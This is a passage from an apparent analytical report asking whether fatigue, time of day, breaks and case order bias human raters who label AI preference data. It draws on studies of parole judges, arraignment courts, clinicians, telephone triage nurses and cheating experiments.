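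The project seems to exist only as a conference poster, so there is little information about how the team found and combined the samples. Still, journals' preference for positive results usually inflates a pooled effect, so that preference is unlikely to have masked a strong effect here. The more serious limitation is that opposite effects in different groups would cancel out in the average. The results for the students and offenders suggest this, as do those for Gunia's morning and evening types, but each of these contrasts rests on results close to the threshold of significance.

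### Moral dilemmas and lost sleep

A rater who compares two replies to a question about lying to an employer, for example, has to judge someone else's conduct. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* (Cellini, Lotto and colleagues, 2017) tested something closer to this. The study gave 60 students one set of 20 dilemmas at 9:00 and a matched set at 17:00 the same day. Twelve dilemmas in each set involved killing one person to save several, as in the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one. The other eight were everyday temptations, such as stealing or lying for personal advantage. The students said whether they would perform each action and rated its moral acceptability from 0 to 7.

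In the life-and-death dilemmas, participants judged the killing more harshly in the afternoon but were no less willing to carry it out. Average ratings for the trolley-type cases fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, depending on the group. For the everyday temptations, ratings of acceptability hardly changed, but participants more often said they would give in. Among those who stayed awake all day, for example, the share rose from 40% to 54% for violations that harmed nobody and from 34% to 44% for harmful ones. The paper's overall conclusion, that moral decisions did not change across the day, therefore fits only the life-and-death dilemmas.

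Neither change is clearly an effect of the hour, because the 17:00 session always came second. Participants also answered faster the second time, and Cellini and colleagues suggest that the students may have learned the structure of the dilemmas or used their earlier decisions as a reference point. Fatigue is an even less likely explanation. Forty of the students napped at midday and felt less tired afterwards, yet the shifts in their answers did not differ reliably from those of the students who stayed awake. The latter group reported about the same fatigue at both sessions, so the experiment hardly tested tired people.

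Cellini and colleagues regard their results as consistent with three earlier studies of sleep deprivation, and conclude that moral decisions are not sensitive to short-term changes in a person's condition. Dishonest behavior could be more sensitive. Kouchaki and Smith describe a 2011 study by Barnes and colleagues in which people who slept less behaved less ethically at work, though a stressful job might cause both the poor sleep and the misconduct. In the experiment by Ingram and colleagues, students who slept badly cheated no more than those who slept well (p = 0.94). The evidence that short sleep impairs attention is much stronger than the evidence that it affects moral standards.

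### Time pressure

Many tired raters are also in a hurry, especially if they earn a fixed amount per comparison. In 2012, Shaul Shalvi and colleagues reported that people under time pressure were more likely to lie about a die roll, in two studies with 72 participants each. They inferred that people's first impulse is to serve themselves and that honesty takes time. If that were true, a rater who rushed through the last hour of a shift would be more likely to cut corners dishonestly, regardless of their body clock.

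*Does Honesty Require Time?* reports two preregistered replications of the second study, meaning that the researchers committed to their plans in advance. Neither found that time pressure increased cheating. In the first, with 428 participants, the data were 16 times as likely if there was no effect as under the alternative hypothesis. That experiment tested people in large groups, unlike the original, so the researchers ran another with small groups and 297 participants. Its data were nearly ten times as likely if there was no effect as under the alternative.

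Shalvi's team had earlier defended the claim against a different challenge. In *Honesty requires time*, they pointed out that lying appeared only at the beginning of a rival group's experiment. They took this as support for their theory, but it fits poorly with the idea that people become less honest as they tire.

None of this means that hurrying is harmless. A rater can miss a factual error by reading too fast without being at all dishonest.

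### How far cheating resembles labelling

In most cheating tasks, participants know the correct answer and earn more by giving a false one. A rater usually earns the same whichever reply they choose, so being less able to resist temptation wouldn't push them towards long or flattering replies. The size of the temptation matters too. In the die-roll experiment in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, people who first rolled a low number, and so had the most to gain from lying, were the most likely to cheat.

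Careless paid work is a better comparison, because a rater who skims two long replies and clicks on one is claiming payment for reading they didn't do, much as participants claimed payment for puzzles they hadn't solved. The participants in Kouchaki and Smith's two online experiments were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

We can use this analogy to estimate how much an hour effect might matter. Suppose that in the morning a rater skips the reading on 20% of comparisons and picks a response at random, like the careless rater in Liu and colleagues' model. The rater then judges 90% of obvious pairs correctly. The next table applies the effect sizes from the cheating studies to the rate of skipping, using a standard conversion from standard deviations to odds.

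| Assumed afternoon effect | Comparisons skipped | Obvious pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% |
| Jiang and colleagues, pooled estimate | 22% | 89% |
| Jiang and colleagues, top of the interval | 24% | 88% |
| Kouchaki and Smith, third experiment | 38% | 81% |

The effect in the third experiment would be a serious problem for a labelling company. Under the pooled estimate, accuracy would fall by about one percentage point, which would be hard to notice among raters' existing disagreements. In both cases, the coin flips would reduce sensitivity without shifting the labels in one direction.

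Changes in moral judgement could affect labels more directly, but the effect would depend on whether raters score replies singly or compare them in pairs. If raters became harsher about everything in the afternoon, scores for single replies would fall, but choices between two replies would stay the same because both would be marked down. Harshness could still change a comparison in which one reply helps with something dubious and the other refuses, because it would count against only the helpful reply. Cellini and colleagues found harsher ratings but also a greater willingness to commit everyday violations, which might work against this effect by making the helpful reply look more reasonable.

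Even a clear difference between morning and afternoon labels might come from a change in who is working. *A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* found no significant demographic differences by the time a task was posted. But workers of the same age and sex can still differ in experience or care, and Arechar, Kraft-Todd and Rand (2017), in *Turking overtime*, treat workers' behaviour separately from their characteristics.

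Differences between countries could matter more than time of day. *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* describes a version of the dots task in which participants wrongly chose the better-paid side on 12% of the relevant trials in the Czech Republic, 30% in Japan and 41% in the United States. The 29-point gap between the Czech Republic and the United States is more than twice the 12-point rise from morning to afternoon in Kouchaki and Smith's first experiment. If a project's Czech raters start work while its American raters are asleep, carelessness could appear to vary with server time even though no rater's behavior changes during the day.

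## Judges, breaks and the order of cases

Court records show the same people making similar decisions for hours at a time, so they are a natural place to look for the effects of long work. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings, where prisoners seemed much more likely to get parole just after the judge had eaten than just before. Researchers have argued since 2011 about whether the judges' decision-making changed during a session or the mix of cases did. Any log of preference labels raises the same question about the labelers and the items they compare.

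### The parole hearings

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. About 78% were on requests for parole, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

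Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session. This share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The pattern held when the team controlled for the severity of the crime, previous imprisonments, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. All eight judges were more likely to rule favourably at the start of a session than at the end.

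The "nearly zero" figure comes from the latest positions on a graph, which few sessions reached. The paper also compares the first three cases in each session with the last three, and this gap is smaller but still very large. Among men with a rehabilitation programme and no previous imprisonment, judges ruled favourably in 52–63% of the first three cases and 9–27% of the last three, depending on how long the prisoner had served.

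Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions deplete judges' mental resources, and that depleted judges fall back on the status quo by refusing the request. Later replications did little to support the idea of depletion. Refusing did seem easier, since favourable rulings took an average of 7.37 minutes and 90 written words, compared with 5.21 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones. Nearly half of the rulings the team counted as refusals were postponements. For a rater, the equivalent would be a shift b towards whichever answer needs the least justification.

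Danziger and colleagues did not measure fatigue, hunger or mood, and because the judges ate during every break, the study could not separate the effect of food from that of rest. In an analysis that included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases was significant. The researchers took this as a hint that making decisions is more tiring than the passage of time, but acknowledged that the two measures were closely correlated (r = 0.72).

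### Who came last

The argument depends on late cases being no weaker than early ones. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings, and the judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski of Cornell, who studies judges, said the finding was too neat to be plausible and that he suspected the judges had ordered the cases without the researchers realising it. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

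Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard then interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and reanalysed the data. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) sets out their objections. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each session they usually left until last the prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole. A lawyer with several clients could also choose their order, and might have started with the strongest case. Any of this could make the approval rate fall during a session even if the judges stayed equally alert.

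Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for legal representation. But as Chatziathanasiou points out, they did not say whether the trend had become smaller. They also denied that the order of cases depended on the prison, but they had data on prisons for only five of the 50 days.

Other critics object to the size of the effect. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to d = 1.96, compared with d = 0.04 in the 23-laboratory test of depletion. The psychologist Daniel Lakens wrote that if hunger affected people this strongly, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". We should expect some difference because a judge's morning is much longer than a laboratory task, but the gap is still a good reason to doubt that depletion or hunger explains the whole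 pattern. Explanations based on the mix of cases avoid this objection, because the mix could produce a difference of almost any size.

### How a tireless judge could produce the same curve

Glöckner's explanation does not depend on judges being tired or on anyone deliberately ordering the cases. He simulated a judge who makes no errors and hears 10,000 cases in random order. A favourable ruling is correct in 36% of them. Favourable rulings take longer on average, as in the real data. The judge works in sessions of up to 60 minutes and can roughly tell from the file how long the next case will take. If that case would run past the limit, she takes her break and hears it first afterwards.

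If a judge has five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit on Glöckner's assumptions, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Favourable cases therefore make up about 13% of those she can still hear, although they are 36% of all cases. The other rows of the table follow from the same assumptions.

| Minutes left in the session | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases that fit |
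|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | nearly all | nearly all | 36% |
| 8 | 62% | 92% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

A thick file is enough to make a judge stop for a break, even if she does not know how she will rule on it. Thick files lead to favourable rulings more often, so stopping before them leaves fewer favourable rulings late in a session. Sessions end after different numbers of cases, so the effect spreads over many late positions and the share of favourable rulings declines gradually.

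The same process raises the approval rate after a break. Favourable cases are 36% of the total but take up about 44% of the judge's time, so a case that would cross the 60-minute mark has about a 44% chance of being favourable. That case becomes the first of the next session. Glöckner's simulated sessions started with an approval rate of about 45%.

The steepness of the decline depends on how much the cases vary in length. Glöckner used a standard deviation of two minutes for the calculation above, to avoid generating many negative times, but the real figure was about five. He reports similar results from a more realistic version with a skewed distribution of times. But with his settings for that version, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit into five minutes. The favourable share of those cases would be 28%, and it would never fall below about 25%, however little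 time was left. With realistic timing, the process should produce a clear decline but not a fall to nearly zero.

The explanation also requires the judges to have some foresight, and Danziger and colleagues say they had none. Glöckner therefore simulated a judge who stops only after a case has run past the limit. In that simulation the curve is flat, because whether the judge hears a tenth case depends only on how long the first nine took, which is unrelated to the merits of the tenth.

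But a decline reappeared when he copied a detail of the original analysis. Few sessions reached the latest positions, so Danziger and colleagues had plotted only the first 95% of the data from each session. The case that runs past the limit tends to be a long one, and long cases are more often favourable, so cutting cases from the end of a session removes too many favourable rulings. Combined with a slight tendency for each ruling to resemble the one before, this produced a fall of about 15 percentage points in the version without foresight. It also made the decline steeper in the version with foresight. However, the 2011 paper mentions the cut only for its graphs, so it may not affect the regressions.

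Glöckner estimates that these processes could account for 15 to 45 points of the roughly 60-point fall. They can't easily explain the high approval rate for the first case of the day, since judges would rarely carry a case over from the day before. He could not test his account on the real rulings because Danziger's team did not have the data providers' permission to share them.

### New data from the same boards

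Levav and Avnaim-Pesso later returned to the same parole boards with two economists. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analyses 804 newly collected rulings from 82 days between 2005 and 2008. Without the data cut that Glöckner had criticised, the chance of parole fell from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% at the latest positions. With controls for the prisoner, the judge and the session, each later position lowered the chance by 1.38 percentage points, or about 12 points between the first case and the tenth. This effect is substantial but far smaller than the one in the original study.

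The new data also allow a rough test of the objection about lawyers. Prisoners among the first three cases were 17 percentage points more likely than later ones to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying these figures gives a difference of about 3 points in parole rates between early and late cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that lawyers were unevenly spread, but this can explain only a small part of the decline. The decline also remained when the team reweighted the data to even out legal representation.

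The results also fit Glöckner's account fairly poorly. If judges had saved long cases for after the break, the first cases in a session should have been longer than later ones, but Meier and colleagues found no such trend. The decline stayed about the same size when they dropped the last five minutes of every session, and it also appeared when they measured minutes since the break instead of the case's position.

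Whether the order was random is less certain. In 2011, the team said the order depended on when lawyers arrived, but only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer. The 2025 paper cites officials who said that the prison service set the order randomly, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late. The team checked twelve characteristics, including the number of previous imprisonments and behaviour in prison, and having a lawyer was the only one clearly related to a case's position.

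Another result in the paper gives some reason for doubt, because prisoners who appeared later were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point per position. Meier and colleagues conclude that refusing parole leads to more reoffending, and they estimate that parole lowers a prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points. That is a very large effect when only 42% of all the prisoners returned, although the estimate is imprecise (standard error 26 points). Later prisoners may instead have been worse risks in ways that the data don't capture, which would have given the judges some reason to refuse them more often. The team calculates that unmeasured differences would have to matter over three times as much as the measured ones to explain away its results, but no one can directly check whether they do.

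Even if the order was random, depletion may not be the cause. If granting parole is the more tiring choice, a judge who has just granted it should be less likely to do so again. *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, 2019) tested a formal version of the theory on the original data. According to Meier and colleagues' summary, it reproduced the main decline but found that judges were more likely to grant parole if they had granted it to the previous prisoner, which didn't fit the theory well. Hunger, irritation or another kind of tiredness could still be responsible.

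### A court with scheduled breaks

Fixed meal times remove one source of bias, since a judge can't take lunch early to avoid a long case. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, studied 96,318 arraignments in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. An arraignment is a first court appearance after arrest, at which the judge decides whether to release the defendant unconditionally or impose a restriction, usually bail. The day shift ran from 9:00 to 17:00 with lunch at 13:00, and the evening shift from 17:00 to 1:00 with dinner at 21:15.

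In the raw figures, the release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9:00 and 11:00. Most of this was due to changes in the cases over the shift, such as the share of felonies and the type of defence lawyer. After adjusting for these and other characteristics, the study found a decline of about 6 points between 10:00 and 13:00, and a similar one between 18:00 and dinner. It found no decline in the sessions after lunch or dinner.

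The release rate also did not recover after meals. It was 0.5 points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before (95% confidence interval −2 to 3). The cases on either side of lunch were similar, so this is a better test than comparing the start and end of a session. If fatigue had caused the whole 6-point decline, a 75-minute break should have reversed more of it. Either the fatigue outlasted lunch, or something else about the cases changed during the morning. The dinner results are less informative because judges sometimes worked through the break.

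Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether judges relied more on prosecutors as a session went on. In 39,157 cases with a recorded request, they found no clear change in agreement over time or after lunch. But agreeing may not have been the easy option, since judges released more than 40% of the defendants for whom prosecutors had requested bail. A study of raters would have the same difficulty identifying the default choice. If researchers choose it only after seeing the data, almost any trend can look like fatigue.

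Torres and Williams studied a much smaller sample of 284 bail cases in New Jersey. Shroff and Vamvourellis report that the pair found some evidence that fatigue affected the amount of bail and how much judges engaged with defendants, but none that it affected how often judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations. A tired judge may therefore give a case less attention without changing the main decision. Similarly, tired raters could write shorter explanations but still choose the same replies.

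### Fasting, lost sleep and consistency

*Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) found that fasting made judges more lenient, based on roughly half a million cases before 10,000 judges. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsher, since observant Muslims go without food and water from dawn to sunset during Ramadan. Courts assigned the cases to judges at random. The length of the fast also varied for reasons unrelated to crime, because Ramadan moves through the seasons and daylight depends on latitude.

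The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* reports that Muslim judges acquitted about 40% more defendants on average during Ramadan, and that each extra hour of fasting made acquittal 10% more likely. Non-Muslim judges showed no such increase. Higher courts also reversed fewer of the Muslim judges' decisions, which makes it harder to attribute the acquittals to carelessness.

The result doesn't isolate hunger, though. Ramadan also changes when people sleep and eat, and it has a religious meaning that skipping lunch doesn't. In another news report on the study (2023), one of the researchers suggested that the idea of clemency in the ritual might explain the leniency. Longer fasts may strengthen that influence as well as hunger, so the effect of each extra hour could also have more than one cause. The study is good evidence against a general rule that hungry judges are harsh,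 but it doesn't show what a skipped meal would do on an ordinary day.

The evidence that sleep loss makes judges harsher is disputed. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (2017), Kyoungmin Cho and colleagues compared American sentences just after the spring clock change, when people tend to lose some sleep, with sentences on other days. They concluded that sleepy judges punish more harshly. The legal scholar Holger Spamann replied in 2018 that the result depended on how the team had transformed and restricted its data, and that sentences from later years did not show it. This leaves little support for a shift towards harshness. People lose at most an hour of sleep to the clock change, so these studies can't show what several short nights would do.

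Leniency can also rise over a sequence of cases. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues found that decisions became more lenient with each case, that the effect persisted over breaks, and that it was stronger among experienced decision makers. Meier and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work, set in an asylum court where judges decided no more than five cases a day. Fatigue would probably have little effect over so few cases, and it should ease after a break.

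Plonsky and colleagues propose that decision makers want to be consistent, or at least to appear so. Suppose a judge grants asylum to one applicant and then hears a slightly weaker case. If she refuses the second applicant, he may appeal, citing the first decision, whereas a successful applicant has no reason to complain. She can avoid this risk by being lenient, but each favourable ruling adds a precedent that later applicants can cite. A lunch break doesn't erase those precedents, which would explain why the effect persists. Raters whose employers check them for consistency might also stick to an early choice, such as a preference for cautious replies, and this could look like a growing bias caused by time on task.

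These studies don't show a consistent direction of effect that an auditor could assume for raters. Leniency fell later in the sequence in the Israeli data and rose in Plonsky's, while the American arraignments showed a modest decline in two sessions and none in the other two. The Ramadan effect is large, but it concerns a month of religious practice, not the hours of an ordinary working day. Chatziathanasiou objects to writers on AI and law citing hungry judges as a reason to introduce automated decision aids, because this makes human judgement look more arbitrary than the evidence warrants. The parole study would be an equally poor reason to replace human raters with AI judges.

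### When the next item ends the session

Glöckner's simulation may be more relevant to labelling than to the court it modelled, because a rater can often see both replies before deciding whether to start, while the simulated judge had to guess a case's length from the outside of its file.

Suppose half of a rater's comparisons involve code and take six minutes each, and the other half involve ordinary chat and take two. The rater picks the longer reply in 70% of the code comparisons and 50% of the chat ones, no matter how long the session has lasted. The rater also won't start a comparison that would run into a planned break. For most of the session, the rater picks the longer reply 60% of the time. With less than six minutes left before the break, only chat comparisons fit, and the rate drops to 50%. If the rater stops because the next comparison involves code, that comparison comes first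 after the break, where the rate is 70%.

An analyst who saw only the time of each label might conclude that fatigue weakens the rater's preference for longer responses and rest restores it. A log that leaves out unfinished comparisons could create a similar pattern even if the rater never looks ahead. The comparison on the screen when a session times out is more likely to be a long one, and it is missing from the data, much as the final parole cases were missing from the graph.

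More labels from the same setup would only make the false trend look more certain. Analysing code and chat separately would remove the trend in this example. But a rater might also stop because a prompt is upsetting or a reply is full of unfamiliar medical terms, and a typical log has no field for either.

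## Doctors and nurses over a working day

Decision fatigue is the disputed idea that making many decisions makes later ones less careful or more reliant on defaults. Much of the recent research on it comes from medicine, where clinics and hospitals keep time-stamped records of many decisions. Many of these studies compare early patients with late ones and find a difference. A Swedish study of telephone nurses also found a difference, but very little of it remained when the researchers compared calls answered in the same half-hour by nurses at the end of a shift and nurses who had just started.

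### From the first appointment to the last

Doctors seem to order fewer cancer screening tests as the day goes on. Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, studied 33 practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Among 19,254 women due for breast screening, clinicians ordered it for 63.7% of those with appointments around 8:00, 48.7% at 11:00, 56.2% at noon and about 48% at 17:00. Orders for colorectal screening fell from 36.5% to 23.4% over the day. The patients' recorded characteristics were similar at all hours, and the decline remained when the team compared each clinician's orders only with their own at other hours.

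Several explanations besides fatigue remain, and Hsiang and colleagues mention most of them. Clinicians fall behind schedule, and a conversation about screening is easy to put off until the next visit. Patients with late appointments may want to get home. A clinician who has heard several people decline a test in the morning may be slower to suggest it in the afternoon.

The hourly figures don't fit a steady build-up of fatigue very well either. At 13:00, the adjusted odds of a breast screening order (orders divided by non-orders) were 0.64 times their 8:00 level. They were 0.68 times that level at 15:00 and 0.49 times at 16:00. Fatigue that grew after lunch should have lowered the odds before 16:00 too. Jeffrey Linder, a doctor who studies prescribing, told the medical website Figure 1 that he has a "3 o'clock fade" himself, but also said that primary care doctors have more work than time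 and often run late.

Linder had earlier looked for the same effect in antibiotic prescribing, after reading about the Israeli parole judges. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics later in the day* (2014), about 5% more patients received antibiotics at the end of a clinic session than at the start. Here too, the doctors may have been short of time rather than tired. Some doctors interviewed about urinary infections for *General practitioners' perspectives on treatment decisions and interprofessional care for women* said they were more likely to prescribe under pressure, and one described giving in to a patient's request as "much easier, much faster" than explaining the alternatives. The review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* reports more prescribing in busy sessions, and suggests that higher rates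 outside office hours could be due to a different mix of patients.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger dataset of two million visits to Israeli army clinics and found no consistent trend in antibiotic prescribing. Doctors prescribed antibiotics for 9.7% of upper respiratory infections at 8:00 and 8.8% at 16:00. But the share of visits ending in sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%, and emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch.

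Gutman and colleagues interpret both changes as fatigue, arguing that tired doctors make choices that save effort and suit the army. But they did not adjust the sick leave and referral rates for the reasons soldiers came in. A soldier who wakes up with a fever has good reason to come early, and sick leave granted at 16:00 would excuse a soldier from little of that working day. As in the arraignment study, fatigue could also have explained the opposite trend, since tired doctors might sign notes to avoid an argument.

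The best positive evidence from doctors may be a 2019 study by Emil Persson and colleagues, which covered 848 appointments with orthopaedic surgeons in Sweden over 133 shifts. In *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries*, the team explains that the order of appointments should not have depended on the type or extent of a patient's problem, and that the surgeons had no financial incentive to operate. According to the abstract quoted by Healthcare Economist, the odds of booking an operation fell by 10.5% with each further patient (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 15.8%).

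Andersson and colleagues, a team that includes Persson, describe this as a fall from about 40% for the first patient in a half-day shift to 20% for the last. At 10.5% per patient, a fall that large would take about nine further appointments. The shifts in the data averaged just over six, and the same rate gives about 28% for the sixth patient. This smaller fall would still matter a great deal to patients if the schedule really was unrelated to need. But if staff tended even slightly to book likely candidates for surgery first, the rate would fall in the same way.

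Averages can also hide large differences between doctors. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* (Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg, 2021) compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 doctors. Sixteen ordered fewer tests per patient in the last hour, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.012). The change was statistically significant for only four doctors, and one of them ordered more tests, going from about 15 per patient in the first hour to nearly 22 in the last. If each doctor counts equally, the average fall is about 0.2 tests per patient, but it is more than 0.5 without this one doctor. Preference labels could be just as sensitive to one person's habits when a few raters supply much of the data.

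### Breaks on a Scottish helpline

Telephone nurses' work is closer to labelling, since they judge one case after another and seldom see the consequences. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan et al., 2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 helpline. It measured whether the nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional the same day, which is the safest choice for the caller but uses the most resources.

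The odds of this cautious choice rose by 5.5% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%) with each call since the nurse's last break, and by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. If nurses referred half of their callers straight after a break, they would refer about 60% just before the next one. A directional shift b would look like this in a log of preference labels, with raters leaning further towards the cautious reply until they rest.

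The time since the start of the shift had no significant effect, so if fatigue explains the pattern, breaks must restore nurses almost completely several times a day. Alternatively, nurses may go longest without a break when the lines are busy, and busy periods could bring a different mix of callers or more pressure to finish each call.

### What 45% means

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers found a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they tested for decision fatigue. Chance alone would produce only about 5%, unless a very large number of negative results went unpublished and so raised the share among published results.

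The 45% figure doesn't show that fatigue was the cause. A change in the mix of patients can produce a significant trend just as easily, and with enough records even a small change will produce one. Nor does the figure mean that the effect is absent more than half the time, since small studies can easily miss a real effect. Maier and colleagues combined the results in a narrative synthesis, so their count of significant results doesn't measure the size of the effect.

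They also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently. For example, Trinh and colleagues expected tired doctors to order fewer diagnostic tests, while Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, counted possibly unnecessary head scans as one sign of fatigue. Maier and colleagues propose defining decision fatigue as a tendency towards "less effortful decisions" as the burden of earlier ones accumulates. With this definition, researchers still have to decide, ideally in advance, which option takes less effort.

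### Two shifts, one queue of callers

Andersson and colleagues' study was a registered report, which means the journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before the team had access to the data. They had first explored about 203,000 earlier judgements to find a fair way to compare tired and rested nurses. The new data covered 231,076 phone calls and 174 nurses on Sweden's 1177 helpline in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

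The nurses rate each call on a five-point scale, from "wait" to "immediately". They handle about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, with half an hour for lunch and one or two shorter breaks. Calls go to whichever nurse is available, in essentially random order, so nurses can't do as Glöckner's simulated judge did and leave a difficult case until after lunch.

Nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. This rise in the raw data looks like decision fatigue, but the callers also change over the day, partly because ordinary clinics close in the evening. The nurses change too, since much the same people work most of the night shifts. A nurse at the lower quartile used the top rating for 11.5% of calls and one at the upper quartile for 19.5%. That gap is wider than the one between morning and midnight,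 although some of it reflects the hours the nurses work.

To avoid these problems, the team used the hours when two shifts overlap. On weekday afternoons, nurses who began work between 6:00 and 9:00 take calls alongside colleagues who have just arrived. On average, the morning nurses in the sample had been at work for 6.5 hours and had handled 25.6 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been at work for 0.6 hours and had handled 4.2. The team also adjusted for the half-hour in which each call arrived. Both groups took calls from the same queue, so any systematic difference in their ratings should come from the nurses, not the callers.

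The hypotheses came from the theory of rational inattention. The first was that tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, the rating they gave most often to that type of call, such as chest pain. The second was that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending someone to a doctor is safe and saves further questions.

Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows how the team arrived at these two predictions. In an earlier draft, they predicted that tired nurses would use both the highest and the lowest ratings more often, and that calls would be both shorter and longer. Julia Allan, first author on the Scottish study, and Mona Maier, first author on the systematic review, refereed the plan together and pointed out that some of these predictions were mutually exclusive. In the final version, call length was only an exploratory question.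 Allan and Maier also worried that an afternoon nurse might already be hours into a shift by 17:00, but the team's reply reassured them.

On average, the nurses at the end of their shift rated calls 0.07 points more urgent than the fresh nurses did, on a scale from 0 to 4. The effect size was d = 0.05, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the model) from −0.002 to 0.102. Their odds of choosing their personal default were 1.07 times those of the fresh nurses, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.20.

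The team also compared calls before and after breaks. They selected runs of at least five calls, no more than five minutes apart, on either side of a gap of 8 to 40 minutes. They had planned to count gaps of up to an hour, but lowered the limit after Allan and Maier objected that longer gaps were probably spent on other work. Both estimates went slightly against the fatigue hypothesis. Ratings were a little less urgent before the break than after it (d = −0.04, interval −0.10 to 0.02), and the odds of choosing the default were 9% lower, with an interval that included no difference.

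The Swedish result is hard to reconcile with the Scottish one. At the Scottish rate of 5.5% per call, five more calls should raise the odds of a cautious decision by about 31%, while the top of the Swedish interval corresponds to a rise of about 4%. Both results could be correct, because the two services measured caution differently and Swedish nurses use a decision support system that might keep their ratings steady. But the Swedish result is safer to rely on because the team fixed its outcome and its definition of a break in advance.

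### How strong the Swedish result is

Andersson and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare each hypothesis with the alternative of no effect. In all four main tests, the data were 22 to 67 times more likely if there was no effect than if the predicted effect existed.

For the overlapping shifts, these ratios make the evidence look stronger than it is. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a specified range of possible effects, which the paper describes as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. On a scale from 0 to 4, this treats unrealistically large effects as plausible. A difference of 0.07 points then counts heavily against fatigue, mainly because it is so much smaller than most effects in the range. Scaling the range to the effect the study was designed to detect (d = 0.2) changes the urgency result to about 1.4 to 1 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence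 either way, and reduces the result for personal defaults to about 2 to 1 against. The tests around breaks still favour no effect by at least 10 to 1 with this narrower range.

The interval for urgency is more useful than the ratio because it excludes effects much above a tenth of a standard deviation. The next table converts the Swedish results into the measure used earlier for raters: how often a rater would pick the longer of two equally good replies if work shifted that choice as much as it shifted the nurses' ratings. The raw rows use only the top rating and the others use the average rating, so the comparison is approximate.

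| Nurses compared | What else differs | Equivalent shift b | Longer reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 and midnight | Callers, staff, clinic hours | 0.43 | 61% |
| 8:00 and 18:00 | Callers, staff, clinic hours | 0.32 | 58% |
| Start and end of shift, same half-hour | Probably time since waking | 0.09 | 52% (50–55%) |
| After and before a break | Very little | −0.07 | 48% (45–51%) |

An auditor with only the raw trend would estimate a shift of eight to eleven percentage points. The controlled comparisons suggest a small shift or none. However, the overlap design holds the hour constant, so it can't detect a body-clock effect common to both groups. It tests the effect of time at work, probably mixed with time awake, since nurses who start at 6:00 likely got up earlier.

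The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Nobody asked the nurses how tired they were. The team had to infer shifts and breaks from gaps between calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork. The results come from a single organisation, whose training and guidelines may have affected them. The overlap sample covers ordinary daytime shifts, so it has little bearing on a rater at the end of a night's work.

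The study did not measure whether the nurses were right, which is its most important gap for labelling. If tired nurses had overrated some calls and underrated others by the same amount, their average urgency rating would not have changed. The test of personal defaults would detect some loss of sensitivity β, but only if tired nurses fell back on their usual rating, and it could miss a nurse who made more scattered mistakes.

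### Current workload and accumulated fatigue

A doctor with six complicated patients in the first hour of a shift has a lot to think about but has had little time to get tired. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mental load in the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, using two years of records that log doctors' actions to the second.

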